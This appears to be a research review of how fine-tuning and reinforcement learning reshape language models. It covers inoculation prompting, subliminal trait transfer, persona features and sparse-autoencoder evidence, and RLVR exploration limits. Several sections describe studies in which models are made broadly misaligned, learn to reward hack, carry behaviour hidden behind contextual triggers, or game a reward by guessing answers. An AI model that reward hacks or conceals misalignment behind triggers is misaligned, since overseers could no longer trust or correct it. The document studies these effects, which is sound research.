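The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), mainly used GPT-4.1. The team trained it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still in capitals. They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and a harmless set of unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training prompts greatly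 reduced misalignment in all three cases. When tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A placebo instruction, worded like an effective one but without mentioning the flaws in the code, had no such benefit.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that only the selected responses matter. Training favoured the same responses, word for word, with and without inoculation, but the resulting models differed. Treating the model as a table with a separate row for each prompt does not explain the difference, because neither version of the training could then affect the answer to a question about dictators.

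*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal account of what the instruction does. Imitating a set of responses is like following an implicit reward, equal (apart from a constant) to

β log(q(y)/π₀(y))

where q(y) is how often the training data contain response y and π₀(y) is how probable the model made it beforehand. This is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, solved for the reward. Suppose 90 percent of the training answers to some prompt are insecure and the model would have given such an answer 1 percent of the time. The implicit reward is then β log 90, or 4.5β. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the model's own rate to 60 percent, the implicit reward for the same answers falls to β log 1.5, or 0.4β. Training has less left to teach, so there is less to spread to other prompts. Tan and colleagues describe the mechanism in much the same way, as making the trait less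 surprising.

If this is right, an instruction should inoculate better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But none of their instructions made the Qwen base model cheat before training, and inoculation still worked on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to bring out either the bad advice or the general misalignment before training. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattering users who propose solutions to mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

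Inoculation may also shift a behaviour to particular prompts rather than prevent it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out general misalignment in their inoculated models, although they had not used it in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more broadly in its subtitle that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back in Qwen models. The best predictor was how closely the model's internal state after reading a prompt resembled its state in the inoculated training context. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that what a model learns under one prompt affects its behaviour under others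 through the internal activity those prompts share.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training responses that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any continuation that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student model, which never sees the instruction, learns to imitate the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names the cat more often than before.

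A filter that examines responses one at a time can't remove the trait, because no single response expresses it. In a population of responses, selecting strings of numbers would not affect answers about animals.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, that step cannot move it further from the teacher's goal and will usually move it closer.

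In the three-weight model, suppose x is a number prompt and x′ is the question about animals, with "yes" meaning "cat". The teacher trains on x′ alone, and one step moves its weights from zero to (0.5, 0, 0.5). As a side effect, the teacher's probability of "yes" at x rises to 0.62. The student starts with all weights at zero and trains only on x, with 0.62 as its target. Its error is −0.12, so its weights become (0.12, 0.12, 0). Its logit for "yes" at x′ is now 0.12, although it never trained on x′.

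For the general proof, let d be the teacher's change of weights and J the table of rates at which the outputs on the imitation data change with each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With a squared loss, the student's step is a positive multiple of JᵀJd. Its inner product with d is the same multiple of dᵀJᵀJd, the squared length of Jd, which is never negative. Since d was a gradient descent step on the teacher's own loss, the student's step can't increase that loss, at least to first order.

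The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, because otherwise d and the student's step refer to different things. If a student's features for x′ were (−1, 0, 1), imitating the teacher on x in the same way would make "yes" less likely at x′. Cloud and colleagues reported that traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 number sequences using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The rank sets how many directions an adapter can add. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of every conversation. With the usual Qwen system prompt in both training and testing, one set of students named the wolf in 50 percent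 of answers, compared with 9 percent before training. Without a system prompt in testing, the same students named it in 13 percent. The researchers found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

These results are consistent with the theorem. The theorem covers a teacher that has taken a gradient step, while the teachers here only had an instruction in their prompt. It also guarantees only the direction of the student's change, not that the change is large enough to notice. The experiments show that sharing a starting point is not enough to make the effect large.

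### Characters from pretraining

Defenders of the breeding comparison have a good reply to most of these experiments, which is that fine-tuning selects among characters rather than single responses. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, sets out this view but does not claim it is original. On this view, a model learns during pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its texts. Further training then refines its picture of one character, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is.

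The security-course control follows naturally. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as honest with probability 0.99 and malicious with probability 0.01. An honest assistant puts an undisclosed flaw in 1 percent of its code and a malicious one in 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, a single flawed answer raises the probability of malice to

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters write it equally often, so the probability of malice stays at 0.01. Since Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation, this kind of updating is literally selection on standing variation, with the characters as the variants. The characters here come from pretraining, whereas in the experiment with Alice and Bob, researchers put two such characters into the model.

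Marks and colleagues also cite experiments that involve no bad behaviour. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may then state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer would. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It then responded in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of such responses.

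Evidence from inside the models supports this reading. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to 1,000, and then to the ten with the most control over misalignment. In pretraining text, the strongest of these responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was already more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, a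 level at which the test questions showed no misalignment. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned o3-mini models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The team also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

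Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the Qwen model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

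But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The model may have lost the capacity to represent a bad adviser at all, in which case the experiment would be weaker evidence about why the advice spreads. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already had assistant training, so they may not come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues' search through web documents and the OpenAI autoencoder are better evidence on whether they do.

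Marks and colleagues caution that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it builds later, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their view than it is. They are also unsure how fully their view explains assistants.

### Which results need characters and which need shared parameters

Parameter sharing alone predicts that training on bad car advice will change answers to other questions, but not that the change will be towards malice rather than, say, bad spelling or an interest in cars. The persona reading does predict malice, which is its main advantage. Its main difficulty is explaining subliminal learning. If a string of numbers contained evidence that its author loves cats, a student with a different base model should be able to pick it up too, but such students generally don't. The theorem explains why the starting weights matter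 without referring to characters.

| Result | Selection among characters | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice in one field causes general misalignment | Predicts it, including the direction | Predict some wider change, but not its direction |
| A prompt that requests the behaviour reduces the wider change | Predicts it | Predict it if the prompt makes the response more likely beforehand |
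| The general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one | Fits | Predict it where inputs share features |
| Correction in chat leaves misalignment in programming | Fits only if the character varies with context | Fit |
| Numbers pass on a preference between models with the same starting weights | Does not predict it | Predict the direction, not the size |

*Shallow Beliefs* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the persona reading. A model was trained on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. It adopted this belief in the sense that it affirmed the claim under direct questioning and in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. If fine-tuning works by inference about the Assistant's character, cheating should then no longer have counted as evidence of bad character, and the documents should have protected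 the model just as an inoculation prompt does. Inoculation prompts left models about as well aligned as those that never learned to cheat, but the documents did not provide this protection. A defender of the persona reading could answer that the model only professed the belief, as the paper's title implies, but would need some way other than the failed inoculation to tell a professed belief from a real one.

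Nadaf tried to separate inference about a character from the accumulation of side effects. If bad data are evidence about their author, the same amount of data should be stronger evidence when it comes from four fields than from one. On the main measure, the log-probability of misaligned answers, training on four fields together had a larger effect than adding up the weight changes from four separate runs. But the test doesn't settle the question, because the result reversed when the measure also included well-behaved answers, and the rate of misaligned answers was not reliably higher than after training on one field.

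Another possibility is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. To distinguish this from selection, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer personality questionnaires as various characters, just as it did before. If the Assistant still becomes malicious while the other characters stay distinct, selection is possible without this damage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad generalisation as still contested. It also cites work in which rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changed rates of emergent misalignment, and in which the usual measure did not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

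The two readings are compatible in that both need shared parameters. A character can affect answers on every subject only because the same weights help to produce all of them, so a table of responses contains no characters. The persona reading adds a claim about which wider changes come most easily to a model after pretraining, which gives a reason to survey its characters as well as its responses before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on test prompts, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, to predict how harmless the answers to each prompt would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between prompts, which gives a rough idea of how informative a survey of internal activity can be.

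## Whether fine-tuning builds new internal computations

A survey of a base model's responses, characters or internal activity can reveal only what the model already contains. How much it reveals about the fine-tuned model depends on whether fine-tuning mainly uses what is already there or adds to it. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use "new" to mean different things.

### Four meanings of "new"

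If reinforcement learning makes a model much better at problems such as 17 × 24, any of the changes in the table could be responsible.

| What changed | Example | What a survey of the base model could find |
|---|---|---|
| An old response became more probable | "408" rises from 1 percent to 36 percent | The response, given enough samples |
| An old computation has a new trigger | The base model checks sums only when it continues a marked exam paper, and the trained model checks them in every answer | The computation, in other contexts |
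| Old computations work in a new combination | The base model can multiply and can recognise an impossible result, and the trained model multiplies again when it recognises one | The parts but not the combination |
| There is a new computation | The trained model keeps track of carried digits, which no part of the base model did | Nothing |

Breeding from standing variation can produce a counterpart to everything in the table except a new computation. The stickleback's low-plate allele became more common, and the high-oil maize combined alleles from different plants. Someone can therefore defend the breeding comparison while accepting that fine-tuning makes new combinations. But the maize shows that new combinations are enough to limit what a survey can predict.

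Whether fine-tuning has built a new computation or recombined old ones depends on the level of description. A neural network only adds, multiplies and applies a few simple functions, so at the finest level every computation is a combination of old ones. The distinction is useful only for parts that researchers can identify and manipulate, such as a feature that responds to errors.

### How a gradient can build a computation gradually

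The model with two weights and the output u × v × x shows how a gradient can build a computation. Let u be how strongly an early layer detects some property of the input, and let v be how strongly a later layer acts on that detector. The input x is 1 and the correct output is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − uv)² and a step size of η, gradient descent gives

u_new = u + η(1 − uv)v

v_new = v + η(1 − uv)u

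If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01. With η = 0.5, the output over the next seven steps is about 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.93. After two steps, both weights have more than doubled, but someone who watched only the model's behaviour would hardly notice a difference.

This works because the gradient has a separate entry for each weight. The entry for u measures how much the loss would change if the detector alone were slightly stronger. A part that helps slightly gets a slight push, and as it grows, the push on the other part grows too. But if u and v are both exactly zero, both entries are zero and neither weight changes. If three weights of 0.1 must work in series, each gets about a tenth of the push it would get in a pair, so a computation with many weak parts grows very slowly at first.

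A breeder who sees only whole animals cannot grade the parts this way. An animal with u = 0.2 and v = 0.1 performs exactly like one with u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. A breeder who rejects an animal for its bad lungs also loses its excellent detector. Selection still favours useful alleles on average over many animals, which is how natural selection built eyes, but each animal supplies only one score for all its genes. The evolution strategy that Hoy and colleagues tested had the same difficulty because it had only 30 scores per round for billions of weights. Both kinds of process can build complex parts, but a gradient can detect much smaller contributions.

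Reinforcement learning combines features of selection and gradient descent. The reward applies to a whole response, as a breeder's judgment applies to a whole animal, and the gradient then distributes credit among the weights that helped produce the response. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends directly on the probability of the correct answer, so a rise from 0.010 to 0.011 immediately lowers the loss. A policy gradient depends on the responses the model samples, and it provides a learning signal only if their rewards differ. Because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, a group of eight failures provides no such signal. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of its groups of eight will contain a success.

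*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests training without any difference in reward. The researchers collected 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. When they trained on these problems, the reward signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

When there is a difference, the gradient strengthens whatever produced the rewarded response, including guesswork. In another experiment from the same paper, the model trained on a single geometry problem and earned rewards for answering "40" without any reasoning. Within 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent.

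### Evidence for old responses and old features

A gradient can therefore build new computations, but this does not show that fine-tuning usually does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's features during RLVR. They trained one sparse autoencoder on internal activity from the original model and from copies saved during training, so each feature stood for the same direction throughout. Their main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had already been trained as an assistant, so it was not strictly a base model.

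The changes were small and gradual, concentrated in about ten features, and largest near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, typesetting marks and breaks between steps, while some that responded to the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

Du and colleagues then scored answers both strictly, requiring a correct answer in the prescribed format, and leniently, requiring only a correct answer. In a short training run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any training, gave 19.2 percent strict and 33.3 percent lenient accuracy. Most of the gain in strict accuracy therefore came from presenting answers in the right format, and the original model could already work out many of those answers.

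Du and colleagues also examined 29 primary-school word problems from a test called GSM8K. A second Qwen model got these wrong before training, when it always chose its most probable next token, and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the model as it was before training, it solved all 29. It was right on 23.5 percent of single attempts, so correct answers were not rare even then. Here training clearly made old responses more probable. They were unlikely to find anything else, though, because problems that change from wrong to right on an easy test are likely to be ones the model could already nearly solve.

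With 2,000 more training steps, the main model's lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which Du and colleagues call a modest but real gain in reasoning. They give no margin of error. The figures match a test of 120 problems, on which the model's correct answers would have risen from 36 to 49, and chance could account for a difference that large. Even if the gain is real, it is unclear from this result which change in the table caused it.

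Du and colleagues tested this question more directly by identifying a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 for reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original. Since the original model already had these features, training must have changed what keeps them active. The change could be a new trigger or a new combination, and the experiment does not rule out a new computation.

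### Learning when to use an old computation

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea of new triggers by building hybrids in which a base model writes the answer with guidance from a model trained to reason. Wherever the reasoning model would produce a different next token, a program uses that model's activity to identify the kind of step the reasoning model is taking, such as checking a result. The program then adds a matching vector to the base model's activity to push it towards the same kind of step. Each hybrid had only 5 to 15 such vectors.

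For four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed on average about 76 percent of the gap in mathematical accuracy between the base and trained models. The program intervened on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The largest of these base models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, its hybrid 95.5 percent and the trained model 97.2 percent. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrids closed between 20 and 28 percent of the gap.

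Hybrids recovered only about 11 percent of the gap for four distilled models, which were trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure could instead reflect a weakness in their method.

For the two larger reinforcement learning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recovery was about 90 percent on GSM8K but only 49 to 60 percent on harder mathematics. The shortfall may come from imperfect vectors or from computations that the base model lacks. Deciding when to check a result is also a computation, because deciding well requires detecting that something may be wrong. The hybrid takes these decisions from the trained model, so the experiment can't show whether the computation behind them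 already existed in the base model.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a more specific case of reuse in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran the distilled model's reasoning through the base model and averaged the base model's internal activity roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted its overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activity made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model's activity produced no backtracking.

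The base model already had a representation that fine-tuning later connected to a new behaviour. The direction seems to represent something more abstract than particular words, since it did not simply raise the probability of words like "Wait". In the two-weight model, this corresponds to the detector u already being there and training supplying the connection v. Gradient descent should often produce this result. If u starts at 1 and v at 0, a single step of the same size as before raises the output to 0.5. When both weights started at 0.1, five steps only raised it to 0.43. The gradient on v is larger when u is larger, so a connection to an existing feature forms much faster than a detector and a connection together.

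The study covered only one model, and Ward and colleagues say they found only one component of the mechanism. Backtracking and activity in the direction each sometimes occurred without the other. Still, the result qualifies the idea that distillation installs new mechanisms, because at least one part of this mechanism existed before distillation.

Some researchers also look at how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning does not update all of a model's parameters, even when developers allow it to. This agrees with what Hoy and colleagues found for GRPO. But the small share of weights changed is weak evidence against new computations. The two-weight model acquired its behaviour through only two weights, and in a model with billions of parameters, 1 percent of the weights is still tens of millions.

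### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO and compared several explanations on that one model. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.00 to 19.32 percent on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's distribution, so that responses it already favours become even more probable. Zhang and colleagues sharpened the distribution without any training, using a method called power sampling. It aims to draw whole responses with probabilities proportional to

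π₀(y)^α

where π₀ is the base model and α was 4. If three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sharpening changes them to about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. On the easier MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2025 problems rose from 9.58 to 13.75 percent, but always choosing the most probable next token gave 13.33 percent. On the 2024 problems, sharpening gave no improvement.

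This failure is not evidence against selection by reward, because sharpening uses no reward. It treats a response's probability as its fitness. Suppose the base model gives four answers to "What is 17 × 24?" with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, and the correct answer, "408", has a probability of 0.01. Sharpening with α = 4 would reduce that to about one in 66 million, because a wrong answer was more common, whereas selection by reward would make "408" more probable. A fairer test of selection is best-of-n sampling from the base model. With 16 attempts per problem, the AIME base model solved 30 percent, so with a perfect checker it would have scored well above the trained model's 19.32 percent on single attempts.

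The trained model did not need a checker during the test, though, and it was trained on a different set of problems, from which Zhang and colleagues had removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. Selection among responses can't explain gains on new problems, so something more general must have carried over through the shared parameters.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the gain depends on a few tokens. At every position, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. The program replaced about 4 percent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.44 percent, which recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

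Four percent of an average 6,217-token response is still about 250 tokens. The replacements also changed what the base model wrote next, and responses became almost twice as long. The table shows the results when the researchers replaced fewer tokens.

| Method | Accuracy of single attempts |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
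| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Forcing the word "Alright", with which the trained model usually begins, recovered about a third of the gain. A new trigger explains this well, since one word can't contain a method for solving competition problems. Most of the remaining gain required the trained model's choice of token, not just knowledge of where to intervene. Simple rules did not reproduce these choices. Forcing "Wait" at positions similar to those where the trained model writes it reduced accuracy to 4.48 percent. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

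These results show where the gain appears in the text, but not where it arises in the network. The trained model ran all its layers to choose each borrowed token. If training had built an elaborate new computation for detecting errors, it might appear in the text only as one "Wait" every few hundred words. Similarly, an examiner who tells a student only "check line six" adds few words to the solution, but may have needed knowledge the student lacks to choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim neither that the gain came from old computations nor that training created reasoning the base model could not produce.

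### Thirteen features that seem to appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the most direct claim that training builds something new. It tracks the features of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58, and reports 13 features whose scores were indistinguishable from zero in the first few checkpoints and significantly positive at the end. Four of these respond, respectively, to the phrase "The final answer is", openings such as "Identify the condition", the phrase "we can write", and action verbs such as "test" and "using". The paper concludes that RLVR constructed these behaviours from scratch and that the base model does not possess them.

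The evidence does not establish that fine-tuning builds new internal computations, partly because of how the score is calculated. The score takes a feature's share of all feature activity on words typical of reasoning, multiplies it by a factor for how evenly the feature responds to different groups of those words, and subtracts the feature's share on all other words. A score near zero can therefore mean that a feature is inactive or that it is equally active on both kinds of words. For example, a feature that accounts for 2 percent of the activity on both kinds of words, with a factor of 1, scores zero. If training raises its share on reasoning words to 3 percent, its score becomes positive and the feature seems to emerge, even though it was already active.

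The choice of probe adds to the problem because the researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint, so its features are directions that describe the finished model well. If the base model represented the same thing in a slightly different direction, this probe would register it only weakly. Their series of checkpoints also starts at step 2, so it does not include the base model. Du and colleagues avoided the bias toward the finished model by training on activity from all stages, including the base model.

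From the autoencoder's 24,576 features, the researchers picked those that started near zero and rose. A feature that merely drifts can also rise smoothly, because successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other. The phrases "The final answer is" and "we can write" are common in mathematical texts, so a base model trained on mathematics almost certainly produces them sometimes. Most of the 13 features may therefore reflect existing responses or computations that fine-tuning made more frequent, like the formatting features that Du and colleagues found.

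Another result in the same paper suggests that such features are a poor measure of ability. The researchers looked for features that emerged only from training on problems of one difficulty level. They found 35 for hard problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts, compared with 4 for medium problems and 5 for easy ones. But training on the hard problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests only from 30.9 to 31.9 percent, while training on the medium ones raised it to 38.1 percent.

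### What a causal test would require

A computation that appears inactive under one probe may still be present in the base model. To show that training built it, researchers would have to intervene in both models. They would first identify the parts of the trained model that carry out the computation and remove them to confirm that the behaviour depends on them, as Du and colleagues did for their arithmetic features. They would then search the base model with a probe trained on its own activity, using prompts that call for the computation.

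Exchanging parts between the base model and the trained model would be the decisive test. If the base model's version of a part works in the trained model, and also works in the base model once activated, training only supplied a new trigger. If all the base model's parts work but the behaviour returns only with the trained model's connections between them, training combined existing parts in a new way. The best evidence for a new computation would be a part of the trained model that no part of the base model can replace, however strongly activated, and that produces the behaviour when transplanted into the base model.

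Even this test can mislead, since a transplanted part may fail only because it no longer fits its surroundings. The search therefore needs controls to check that the method finds a computation the base model certainly has and does not find it in a model that certainly lacks it. Researchers could make such a model by training a small network on data that never require the computation. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark along these lines, with features known in advance, but they report no results from it.

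Whether fine-tuning builds a new computation may also be a matter of degree. In the two-weight model, the initial output was 0.01, too small for a survey of behaviour to detect. But multiplying both weights by ten would have produced the full behaviour, so a test that amplifies existing parts would have found the computation before training. A useful test would therefore measure how much researchers had to amplify or alter the base model's parts before the behaviour appeared.

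## Exploration and long training runs as a source of new variants

In reinforcement learning, a gradient can strengthen a weak computation only if the model samples responses in which that computation affects the reward. Exploration, the range of responses that the model tries during training, therefore limits what a long run can build. Researchers disagree about whether this range ever extends beyond what the base model could already do.

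### How rare a response can be and still be found

When every response in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward doesn't change the parameters, so training can't build on a correct response that the model never samples. This is why reinforcement learning seems limited to standing variation.

How strict the limit is depends on the number of samples. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 48 problems per step with 16 rollouts per problem. The decisive stretch of training lasted about 450 steps, or about 48 × 16 × 450 = 345,600 rollouts. The table shows how often correct responses would turn up in that many rollouts if their probability stayed the same.

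| Probability of a correct response | Expected number in 345,600 rollouts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 35 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | 29% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 0.3% |

These probabilities are for all the correct responses to a problem taken together. Any particular long response is far less likely. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Almost every long rollout is therefore a text the model has never produced before, so the dispute is about new kinds of response rather than new texts.

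A survey of the base model usually takes far fewer samples than training does. If correct responses have a probability of 10⁻⁴, a survey of 128 attempts at a problem will miss them about 99 percent of the time, but training could sample them dozens of times.

### Whether the base model sets a boundary

Researchers usually measure the boundary with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.10 and problem B with probability 0.02, and training raises the first probability to 0.90 but reduces the second to zero. Average single-attempt success rises from 6 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from over 99 to 50 percent.

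*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

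A model that makes hundreds of attempts can also guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest primary-school problems it had solved (those with a success rate below 5 percent). For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they already had and that the base model sets the limit of their reasoning.

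In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that long training runs can go beyond this limit. Their method, ProRL, uses several measures to keep a model exploring, including a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replace with the current model. With a fixed reference model, the penalty limits how much training can multiply a response's original probability. Each replacement lets training multiply that probability again from its new, higher level.

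In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked which questions ProRL's models could solve. They used 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. A ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed 175 that its starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388.

These totals combine tasks with different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but both it and the starting model solved every problem when allowed 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL's single-attempt accuracy was 28 percent, compared with 4 percent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30 percent of the problems and the starting model solved 40 percent. On three puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to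 the largest number of attempts tested.

Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses must be due to chance, since a question with a success rate near the limit of detection can change category between two rounds of sampling. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance is good evidence that the model lost access to more solutions than it gained in this training, though it doesn't show that training can't add any. Losses also outnumbered gains after a different training run on a small model called OLMo, but 83 of the 844 questions the trained model solved were new.

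A model that fails 8,192 times in a row probably has a success rate below 3/8,192, or about 1 in 2,700. A large survey can miss successes that rare, but a long training run can still find them. Wu and colleagues accept that a softmax never gives a response exactly zero probability, and they define their boundary by the number of samples. They have also softened the claim in their title, from RLVR "may not escape its origin" to "may or may not".

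### Sharper steps and new combinations

A solution with several steps can be rare even when every step is fairly common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training raises each step to 0.7, the probability of a full solution becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A model that would probably have failed 128 times in a row before training then succeeds on about one attempt in six.

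To test this, Wang and colleagues invented tasks based on four algebraic systems, such as combining the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They report that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable but also made the models worse at some others, including some single operations.

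Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define a capability by how often the model succeeds. But in their example, the untrained model would solve the problem about once in 411 attempts, so a few thousand samples would almost certainly include a solution.

The oil content of the Illinois maize rose in much the same way. If each of five favourable alleles occurs independently in 30 percent of a population's pollen grains, only 0.24 percent of the grains carry all five. If selection raises each allele to 70 percent, about 17 percent of the grains carry all five. A breeder who looked at a few hundred grains before selection might not find the combination, but could find each of the five alleles. Sharper steps are therefore compatible with selection on standing variation, as long as the survey covers the steps as well as the finished solutions.

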